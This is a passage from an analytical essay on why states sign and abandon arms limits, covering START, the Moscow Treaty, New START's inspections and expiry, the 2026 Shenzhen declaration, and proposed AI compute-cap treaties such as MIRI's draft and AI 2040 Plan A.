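| September 1990 | 2,246 | 10,563 | 2,500 | 10,271 |
| Cap | 1,600 | 6,000 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| December 2001 | 1,238 | 5,949 | 1,136 | about 5,520 |
| July 2009 | 1,188 | 5,916 | 809 | 3,897 |

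When the two sides signed START, its cap probably did restrict Soviet forces. In December 1988 the CIA had projected the forces the Soviet Union would have without the treaty, assuming that it modernised its missiles much as it had in the past. Soviet factories could have supported such a programme for at least a few years. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the signing, and the assumption no longer held.

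Russia inherited the treaty, but the factory that made the SS-18 was in Ukraine. armscontrol.ru's *The Russian Strategic Forces* calculates that the newest version would reach the end of its planned life between 2004 and 2006, or between 2009 and 2011 if engineers extended it by five years. Russia apparently had fewer missiles of this version than the 154 heavy missiles the treaty let it keep. Its budget was also collapsing, so by 2009 it had half the permitted delivery vehicles and about two-thirds of the permitted warheads.

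The American total appears close to the cap mostly because of the counting rules. The Arms Control Association notes that every Trident D-5 submarine missile counted as eight warheads even after the navy had removed some of them. The actual number of warheads on American missiles was falling for reasons that had little to do with START I.

### Cuts by example in 1991

Some of the largest reductions of these years were made without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range land-based missiles from overseas and destroy them. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar measures, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate. *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback In 1991 Matched By Rapid Soviet Cuts* (Savranskaya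 and Blanton, 2016) describes the result as "real disarmament at lightning speed."

Bush had reason to hurry. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across republics that were about to become independent. Withdrawing them to Russia was safest while Moscow still controlled the troops who guarded them. The American weapons Bush offered in exchange had lost much of their value, because a nuclear shell with a range of 25 kilometres, fired from western Germany, would now have landed in a united Germany or a friendly neighbour.

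Gorbachev also said he would go 1,000 warheads below the START I limit. According to a US National Intelligence Council brief from that October, *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991), he wanted to keep nuclear weapons under central authority, was under pressure from the republics to reduce the burden of defence, and hoped to draw the Americans into similar cuts. That last aim would have been hard to achieve if he had let Soviet forces decline without announcing it.

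The announcements were quick because the two countries did not have to agree on definitions or inspections. Without these, neither could confirm what the other had done with its short-range weapons, and outside estimates of Russia's remaining stock still vary widely.

### Paying for compliance

Destroying weapons to comply with a treaty costs money. To eliminate a Soviet missile silo under START I, workers had to remove the missile, drain its toxic fuel, blow up or dig out the silo, and leave the remains visible to satellites. The cost formula omits this expense, which is minor for a rich country, but a poor one can find it cheaper to keep an obsolete missile in the ground than to comply.

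In November 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. This was a little over 0.1 percent of total American defence spending, which was about $300 billion. Over the next two decades the programme helped destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles and about 150 bombers. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons on their territory, including more than 3,000 long-range warheads.

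Many of these missiles would eventually have gone out of service anyway. The money mostly made their removal faster and more certain, since a blown-up silo can't return to use after an economic recovery.

### Why START II needed a lower cap

Bush and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, signed START II in January 1993. It limited each country to 3,500 warheads, including no more than 1,750 on submarines, and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The ban would make a first strike less attractive, because a single attacking warhead can destroy a missile carrying ten.

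The ban fell more heavily on Russia, which kept most of its warheads on land, than on the United States, which relied on submarines. Both countries could convert some missiles by removing warheads, but usually no more than four from each. The United States could therefore reduce a Minuteman III from three warheads to one, but an SS-18 would still have had six, so Russia would have to scrap it. In the last weeks of the talks, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, the Americans made an exception for 105 SS-19 missiles, which Russia could reduce from six warheads to one.

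Scrapping the rest would leave Russia well below the cap. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* reports estimates that Russian forces would fall to about 1,500 warheads by 2010, once other old missiles and submarines had also been retired. The treaty allowed only one warhead on each land-based missile, so to rebuild on land Russia would have to add a new missile, with its own silo or mobile launcher, for every extra warhead. Without that limit, its new SS-27 could have carried three warheads, at a much lower cost per warhead.

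Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee of the Duma, Russia's lower house, said in 1996 that Russia would need 500 to 700 new missiles to reach the permitted level. He put the price at $40–50 billion, including silos and other infrastructure. Rokhlin opposed ratification, so he had reason to choose a high figure. But filling a gap of 2,000 warheads would take 2,000 single-warhead missiles, so he must have expected Russia to keep a good part of its ageing submarine force.

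The number of missiles was not large by Soviet standards. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles between 1976 and 1983, or nearly 140 a year. At that rate, it could have built Rokhlin's missiles in about four or five years. Russia was producing about ten a year in the late 1990s, so building them would have taken it 50 to 70 years.

Russian officials therefore wanted the cap to come down to meet their forces. The United States and Russia agreed at Helsinki in March 1997 to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in a third treaty, START III. Some Russian specialists wanted 1,500:

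| | American warheads | Likely Russian warheads, about 2010 | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| START II | 3,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| START III range | 2,000–2,500 | 1,500 | 500–1,000 |
| Russian preference | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

Every lower cap in the table would have required substantial cuts from the United States and none from Russia. Yeltsin's ministers used the same reasoning to defend START II itself. They said Russia could not afford the forces that START I allowed, so its missiles would decline with or without a new treaty, but only a treaty would make the United States reduce its forces too. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, warned that without the treaty the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads and Russia would become a "second-rate nuclear power."

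Opponents of START II wanted Russia to reject the treaty, keep its SS-18s in service for longer and put three warheads on each SS-27. That would have preserved more warheads for less money. They also worried that the United States could store the warheads it removed from its missiles, about 2,000 by one Russian estimate, and put them back if the treaty failed. And they doubted that START III would follow, because START II already suited the Americans well.

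START II originally required both countries to finish their reductions by January 2003, but a 1997 protocol moved the deadline to the end of 2007. Russian officials argued that the missiles due for elimination would have reached the end of their service lives by then, so eliminating them would cost nothing extra. The Duma approved START II in April 2000, with conditions that the United States never met, and the treaty did not enter into force.

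Later events were an unusually good test of the forecast. Freed from START II's ban, Russia kept some of its multiple-warhead missiles, including several dozen SS-18s. Even so, it declared only 1,537 warheads in February 2011, under slightly different counting rules. It would presumably have had even fewer if it had complied with the treaty.

### The Moscow Treaty

The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of May 2002, usually called the Moscow Treaty, is the clearest case of a treaty that wrote down existing plans. George W. Bush had announced in November 2001 that the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, and said he didn't need arms control negotiations to do it. Russian President Vladimir Putin wanted a written agreement. The treaty repeated Bush's range as the limit for both countries.

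The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia had only a few paragraphs of substance. Its limit on deployed warheads applied on a single day, 31 December 2012, when the treaty also expired. Under its terms, either country could have held any number before then and rebuilt immediately afterwards. The treaty did not define a deployed warhead, require either country to destroy the warheads it removed, or include its own inspections. The United States reached the upper limit in 2009, more than three years early.

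Under the cost formula, the United States gave up nothing, as with its surplus uranium in 1964. Russia also gave up nothing, since a lack of money was already pushing its forces below 2,200 warheads. In return, Russia got legal recognition as America's equal and a treaty that made it slightly more awkward for a later American president to reverse course. This was useful to a country that could not respond in kind, but it was weak reassurance because neither side could check the numbers under the treaty itself.

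### New START and the first count

In July 2009, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, agreed that a new treaty would set the limit on delivery vehicles somewhere between 500 and 1,100, and the limit on warheads between 1,500 and 1,675. The ends of the delivery vehicle range were close to what the two countries already had. Russia's deployed force was a little over 500, and the United States had about 1,100 launchers and bombers, including those not in use.

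They signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Both countries had seven years to meet the limits. Inside Defense printed the official figures from the first exchange of data:

| February 2011 | Cap | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

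Russia was 179 below the first limit, so it could have added a third to its deployed force, but it was only 13 below the warhead limit. Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* points out that 76 of the 1,537 warheads were bombers, which counted as one warhead each, and that Russia had met the warhead limit seven years early. By September 2011 its warhead total had risen to 1,566, slightly above the limit. Russia was also over the third limit, as *Some New START data released* (2011) notes, and would have to remove 65 unused launchers.

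Critics of New START argued in 2010 that Russia would reduce its forces with or without the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. They were probably right about missiles and bombers. Their argument is weaker for warheads, because Russia was starting to deploy new missiles that could each carry several. Without the treaty, it might have deployed somewhat more than 1,550 warheads on far fewer than 700 delivery vehicles.

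The United States had more to cut. By 2020 it had removed 324 launchers and bombers and 427 deployed warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The sacrifice was smaller than these numbers suggest, because many of the launchers were old bombers and empty silos, and the government still had about 3,800 warheads in its stockpile, many of which it could have put back on missiles. Without the cap, the United States probably would have kept some of those launchers, but it would hardly have built more, since it had no pressing wish for a larger force.

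### What inspection added

New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried instead of assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. This made the total more accurate, and it meant that inspectors had to check the missiles.

Each country could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview* explains that ten were for bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were mostly for storage and elimination sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors then counted the covered objects and compared the count with the declared figure. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, so inspectors could follow one from the factory to its destruction. The two governments exchanged full lists twice a year but published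 only totals.

This information was useful even when a country was far below the cap, because that could reassure its rival only if the rival believed the number. The count confirmed that Russia usually loaded its missiles fully, while the United States left many partly empty. Russian planners could see how many warheads the Americans might add in a crisis, and American planners could see that Russia had little room to add any without building new missiles.

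Russia accepted this openness when it was the weaker party, which is hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit. The nature of the weapons probably explains why. The Americans could not use the knowledge that Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers to find its submarines at sea or its mobile launchers in the forest, and a few dozen surviving missiles would be enough to retaliate.

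START I expired on 5 December 2009, and for the 14 months before the next treaty took effect, neither the United States nor Russia had a right to inspect the other's long-range missiles. Without inspections, the Americans could still count Russian silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile.

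## 2001 to 2026: the end of the post-Cold War limits

By the time New START entered into force in February 2011, the ABM Treaty and START II had ended, and Russia had stopped applying the CFE Treaty. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 and New START in 2026. The explanation for Japan's exit in the 1930s, that a state signs while it is short of money and leaves once it can pay, works fairly well for the ABM Treaty, although the country that left was the United States. It works badly for most of the others, even though Russia's economy recovered strongly in the early part of this period.

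### The ABM Treaty and START II

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Bush argued that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states," mainly North Korea and Iran. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. Bush also said that Russia was no longer an enemy. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

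The American budget limit on missile defence had eased, and the ABM Treaty was now blocking something that Congress would pay for. In 1975 the House had voted to close the only American site, but in 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology was ready. Funding for the Pentagon's missile defence agency rose from about $3.6 billion in fiscal year 2000 to $7.8 billion in 2002.

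But the United States could have afforded missile defence in the 1990s. Its legislators changed their minds because the likely attacker had changed. North Korea, unlike the Soviet Union, would have only a few missiles for the foreseeable future, so even a small defence might stop them, which raised v in the cost formula.

The cap of 100 interceptors was not the obstacle either. Bill Clinton's administration had planned to put 100 of them in Alaska, and it asked Russia to amend the treaty because the text did not allow a site there or any defence of the whole country. Russia refused. The military installed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, and by the end of 2017 it had 44 there and in California, less than half the number the treaty had allowed. (Donald Trump ordered a far larger shield in January 2025, meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well. That May he put its cost at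 $175 billion.)

Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. START II had never entered into force, so Russia did not need to withdraw formally. Its Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer accepted a signatory's duty to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. It blamed the American withdrawal and the United States' failure to ratify the later additions to START II.

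Russia was still very short of money and was buying only about half a dozen new land-based long-range missiles a year. Abandoning START II let it keep its old multiple-warhead missiles and later put several warheads on each new one, which was much cheaper than keeping up its warhead numbers with single-warhead missiles. Russia therefore had a financial reason to leave because it had not recovered, the reverse of what the Japanese case would suggest.

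### Russia and the CFE Treaty

In July 2007 Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation in the CFE Treaty. The suspension began that December, and Russia stopped admitting inspectors and supplying the required data. The treaty let a party withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no provision for suspension, so the NATO countries did not accept that Russia was entitled to suspend its participation.

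Putin's main complaint was about NATO. The parties had signed an adapted treaty in 1999 that replaced the two alliances' ceilings with national ones, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Meanwhile, NATO had admitted the Baltic states, which were not parties to the treaty and so had no ceilings. Russia also objected to the limits on its own forces in the north and south, and to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic.

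Russia is unlikely to have left the treaty to build a bigger army. Its military spending had roughly doubled since 2000 after inflation, a recovery that resembles Japan's, but it was still below its ceiling for tanks, and in 2008 it began a reform that took most of its tanks out of active units. Only the regional limits caused it real difficulty, especially in the south, where it went to war with Georgia in August 2008.

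Russia gave formal notice in 2023 that it would leave the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It left that November, and the NATO members suspended the treaty in response. Open-source analysts had by then confirmed the loss of more than 2,000 Russian tanks in Ukraine, and the army was taking old ones out of storage. Russia was expanding its arms factories, but the treaty's ceilings did not limit the number of tanks it could send to the front.

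### The INF Treaty

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a land-based cruise missile, the 9M729, at a range that the INF Treaty banned. Russia had deployed some of these missiles by early 2017. On 2 February 2019 the Trump administration suspended US obligations under the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia announced its own suspension, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The United States tested its own land-based cruise missile on 18 August.

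Russia denied the charge and said the missile's range was just under the 500-kilometre limit. It claimed in turn that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. All NATO governments accepted the American finding. American intelligence officials described a long programme in which Russia had tested the missile from both a fixed and a mobile launcher, apparently to hide its purpose.

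Both governments also had a reason to leave the INF Treaty because of missiles held by countries outside it. Putin complained in 2007 that several of Russia's neighbours were acquiring medium-range missiles that only Russia and the United States were barred from having. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

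It is difficult to say how much the Russian recovery mattered. American officials dated the start of the programme to the mid-2000s, when Russia's defence budget was growing but still modest. Russia was already developing a similar missile for its ships, a type the treaty did not limit, so a land-based version would not have added much cost. A shortage of money had not forced the Soviet Union to sign in 1987 either, so the treaty is a poor test of what happens when a shortage ends.

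### New START's suspension and expiry

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in February 2021. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the United States formally declared that Russia was not complying.

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. He cited Western support for Ukraine, which he said included help with drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, and said that any future count should include British and French weapons. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but, like the CFE Treaty, no procedure for suspension. Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

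The last figures that both sides exchanged are from September 2022:

| September 2022 | Cap | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

Russia had added only 19 deployed missiles and bombers since the first count in 2011 and was still 160 below the treaty's limit. Its factories were producing perhaps 20 land-based long-range missiles a year by the mid-2010s, at least twice the rate of the late 1990s, but these mostly replaced Soviet missiles that were wearing out. Russia was only one warhead below the treaty's separate warhead limit, so that limit may have held it back a little.

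In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by two arms control specialists, point out that the offer covered only the numerical limits, not the definitions or inspections. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that Moscow said it never got an answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Daily Sabah reported that Trump called it badly negotiated and said he wanted "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that included China.

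For a few days it seemed the limits might survive informally. Lewis and Stein discuss a press report that American and Russian envoys had made a handshake deal to stay within them for six months, but American officials later denied it. DeCamp wrote in late September that there was no sign of either country having deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since a submarine can leave port with more warheads on each missile without anyone outside the navy knowing.

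### What the two countries could build now

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russia spent 7.1 percent of its economic output on the military in 2024, compared with 3 to 4 percent in most years from 2000 to 2019. The extra money has gone mainly to the war in Ukraine. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is years late, and a failed test in September 2024 left a crater where the launch silo had been. Cotidianul's *Rusia*, a Romanian news report from November 2026, describes crews lowering a new Yars missile into a silo as part of that year's planned rearmament. It puts the number of Yars missiles in service at about 200, each able to carry up to four warheads.

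The United States has much more money but is also struggling to build new weapons. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that U.S. nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, 25 percent more than it had estimated two years earlier. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of the Sentinel, its next land-based missile, at $141 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 figure. The Minuteman III, which the Sentinel will replace, has been in service for more than five decades, though its designers expected it to last ten years (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*).

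The United States and Russia both face serious capacity limits on missiles and submarines, so a new cap on these at roughly the New START level would barely constrain them for several years. But both have warheads in storage, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that they could roughly double their deployed forces by loading existing missiles and bombers more fully. The US Navy could also reopen the 56 missile tubes it closed under New START, four on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. Lewis and Stein think the closures were fairly easy to reverse.

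In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Balzer (2026) argues that the US administration would be right to put more warheads on its missiles. A treaty like New START would forbid much of this, so a cap on warheads would now constrain the United States, even though a cap on launchers would constrain it very little.

### Recovery, outside rivals, violation and hostility

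| Treaty | Had scarcity eased? | A rival outside the treaty | Alleged violation | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Yes, in Congress | North Korea, Iran | No | Low |
| START II | No | No | No | Low |
| CFE | Partly, but Russia was under its tank ceiling | Baltic states, in a small way | Yes, by both sides | High |
| INF | Yes, in Russia | China, above all | Yes, mainly by Russia | High by 2014 |
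| New START | In part, for warheads | China; for Russia, Britain and France | Yes, over inspections | Very high |

START II and the CFE Treaty are the clearest evidence against the recovery explanation. Russia dropped START II because it could not afford to comply in the way it wanted, and it suspended the CFE Treaty shortly before cutting its tank force. New START is a weaker counterexample because Russia was very close to the warhead cap. But Russia suspended the inspections and kept the cap, which suggests that building more warheads was not its main aim.

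The months since February 2026 also suggest that states do not readily sign a treaty just because it writes down existing limits. Two countries whose missile programmes are late and over budget would give up little by capping their launchers, but they have not even begun negotiating a cap.

Russian violations explain less about the end of these treaties than they seem to. Russia's violation of the INF Treaty gave the United States a good reason to leave, but it cannot explain why Russia wanted the banned missile. Russia's violation of New START came after the rupture over Ukraine and was largely a result of it.

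Outside rivals better explain the American exits, and political hostility the Russian ones. When the United States left a limit or let one lapse, it was usually concerned about states that had not signed: North Korea and Iran in 2001, and China in 2019 and 2026. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty and New START during quarrels with the West over NATO and Ukraine, partly to apply pressure. Hostility cannot explain the end of the ABM Treaty, because Bush announced the withdrawal three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when relations with Moscow were unusually warm. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia.

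These causes are hard to separate completely. Russia was able to quarrel with NATO in 2007 partly because oil had made it richer, so its recovery may have contributed to the hostility even where it did not make Russia want more weapons. China had never signed New START, but its economic growth helped to end the treaty by paying for the arsenal that made American officials lose interest in a two-party agreement.

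### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, thought that hostility between states would almost always defeat arms control. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that states want limits because they are afraid of fighting each other, but the same quarrel that might lead to war also prevents them from agreeing on limits that matter. Once the quarrel fades, he argued, they can agree easily but have little need to.

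Much of the record since 1991 supports him. The United States and Russia negotiated the Moscow Treaty in a few months in 2002, when they were on friendly terms and both were already reducing their forces. No treaty limited their nuclear forces in 2026, when there was a war in Europe and the three largest nuclear powers were all modernising their arsenals.

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, predates Gray's book but contains the best reply to it. It argued that potential enemies share some interests, including avoiding a war that neither wants and spending less on preparing for one. If so, a bitter rivalry can increase the demand for limits as well as the obstacles to them, and the obstacles need not always outweigh the demand. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.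 Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

Gray could answer that such agreements limited little, and he would have a point about the launcher numbers in SALT I. The ABM Treaty is harder for him to explain, because it closed off a kind of weapon that clearly worried the Soviet government when each side had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. The Washington treaty is also hard for him to explain, because it stopped work on American battleships already on the slipways while Japan and the United States regarded each other as likely enemies.

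Gray's argument is also hard to reconcile with how treaties end. In 2001 the Bush administration treated the end of the Cold War as a reason to discard the ABM Treaty, which should have been safe if good relations make limits easy. Friendlier relations removed obstacles to an agreement, but they also greatly reduced interest in keeping one. Gray was probably right that intense hostility keeps treaties shallow, but the deepest limits seem to have come from rivals who feared each other and were still willing to talk.

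Maurer and Maurer put more weight on fear, arguing that major breakthroughs have depended on rivals fearing American power and that Chinese and Russian leaders did not fear it in 2023. They recommended more American weapons as the best route to a treaty, and predicted no serious agreement until the contest over Ukraine was resolved and China had concluded that expansion was not worthwhile. Russia's behaviour since then fits only part of their account. It offered to keep the old limits, and in September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday." Russia evidently sees something to lose from a competition in warheads, which the United States could win quickly.

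### The Shenzhen declaration and after

Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the three countries' leaders had met together. They issued a four-point declaration, whose last point concerned nuclear weapons. It reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons," according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). It contained no numbers, timetable or means of verification. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin afterwards acknowledged it was not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply.

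Very little of this was new. Reagan and Gorbachev first used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Those five have also had a formal dialogue since 2010. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that the dialogue has produced no tangible results and that Trump turned down Putin's one-year offer.

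China has long said that it will not discuss limits until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi left this condition out of his statement at the summit. This was the one faint sign of movement, though he may have omitted the condition out of politeness to his guests. On the same day, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

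Russian officials quickly lowered expectations. The newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said on 20 November that there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three. On 26 November the news agency Bashinform (2026) reported that Yuri Ushakov, Putin's aide, had said no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, though the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves. No negotiations had begun by the end of November.

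Limits like those in New START would not constrain China for years, so the burden of a cap does not explain its refusal to join. The European Council on Foreign Relations analysis *From declaration to feasibility* cites Jeffrey Lewis's judgment that China would probably stay under the limit of 700 deployed launchers even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. China has about 600 warheads in total, far below the limit of 1,550. Joining would also give it formal equality with the two larger powers, which Japan's admirals demanded in 1934.

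Numerical limits matter less to China than inspections do. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, argues that China relies on secrecy to protect a fairly small force. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so enough of them must survive an attack for it to retaliate, and exchanging data would help an enemy find them. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, and it is worse for China than it was for Russia in 2011, since Russia had more warheads and decades of experience with inspectors.

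China would object even more to a freeze at present levels, which the Arms Control Association's editorial recommends for all five powers. Portal Obronny gives stockpiles of about 600 warheads for China, 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. A freeze would fix the ratio at roughly one to six to seven. Russia and the United States would lose some planned improvements, but China would have to stop its build-up altogether.

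Trump expects China to catch up in nuclear weapons within five years, according to stol.it's *USA sprechen mit Russland und China über atomare Abrüstung*. To match the American stockpile by then, China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year, but Pentagon estimates suggest it has recently added about 100 a year at most. The forecast is surely too high, but if Trump believes it, he has reason to refuse any treaty that leaves China out.

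Equal limits on three countries would also leave each one outnumbered by the other two combined, a problem that does not arise with only two countries. If each could have 700 launchers, it could face 1,400. American planners who want to deter Russia and China at the same time may find equality with each of them too little, but the three countries cannot each have as many launchers as the other two combined. Adding more countries does not make this easier. Peskov said in October that talks could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), but both governments have been reluctant to join because their forces are smaller.

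The most plausible next step is a much more modest agreement, suggested by ECFR, in which the United States, Russia and China would notify each other of missile launches so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily notified the United States of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

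## 2023 to 2026: proposed compute caps and the chip shortage

As the nuclear limits were running out, AI researchers began drafting treaties with compute caps, which would limit the computation developers use to train AI models or the computing hardware they may hold. No government has accepted such a cap, but some drafts include specific numbers, so it is possible to estimate how much a state would give up.

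### What a compute cap would limit

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they run and for how long. Researchers often measure hardware in H100s, after an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this table assumes half that speed:

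| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | 1,980 years |
| 750 | 7 hours | 31 days | 42 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 116 days |

The last column matches the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025, which was for xAI's Grok 4 model. The times are approximate because very large clusters lose some efficiency and small ones may not have enough memory for a big model.

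A cap on the size of a single training run would leave the hardware in place. A company with 100,000 H100s could obey a cap of 10²⁴ operations for years and then exceed it in an afternoon. A cap on installed hardware would make this harder, much as the Washington treaty limited ships rather than how navies used them. But the chips that train models also run them for customers, so a hardware cap would restrict many ordinary uses of AI. Governments could also cap the growth of computing power, which would resemble the Washington schedules for replacing old battleships.

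Researchers chose training compute as the measure because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Developers can also calculate it before training starts, but they can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Large amounts of compute are also fairly hard to hide, because a leading model needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

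Checking how a country uses its chips is harder than counting them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, and governments could start using them with little preparation. A determined cheat could probably defeat the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further.

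Baker and colleagues also warn that a rule can be verifiable without being useful. Inspectors might prove that a developer used fewer than a set number of operations without showing that the model was safe.

### Three proposals

In 2023 two AI policy researchers drafted a treaty that would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. GPT-4, released by OpenAI that March, had taken roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so governments would have had to withdraw it. The parties would meet every year to review the cap. Any of them could leave on six months' notice, on the same grounds the ABM Treaty had allowed.

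In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like present methods. The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but it lets people keep using existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

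The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing this agreement. Its members would move their AI chips into monitored data centres, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret cluster of that size would take about four years to reach the banned level.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. Some capable models were already only slightly above the cap of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They expect better algorithms to make future models trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable, so their agreement would also restrict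 some AI research. They acknowledge that it would cede the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The third proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026, according to Semafor. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It is a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

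In Plan A both countries declare their computing hardware and stop all new training while they negotiate. They then let training resume, provided leading companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) describes the rules for hardware. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspection, and eventually either government could halt the chips remotely. A consortium of countries would set a compute ceiling for all companies.

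The three proposals treat hardware very differently:

| | Largest training run | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations | Governments report large concentrations of chips | Yearly review of the cap as algorithms improve |
| MIRI researchers' draft | 10²⁴ operations for new models | No more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Bans on some research |
| Plan A | A ceiling set by the consortium | Growth continues under inspection | Open research, with bans on methods judged unsafe |

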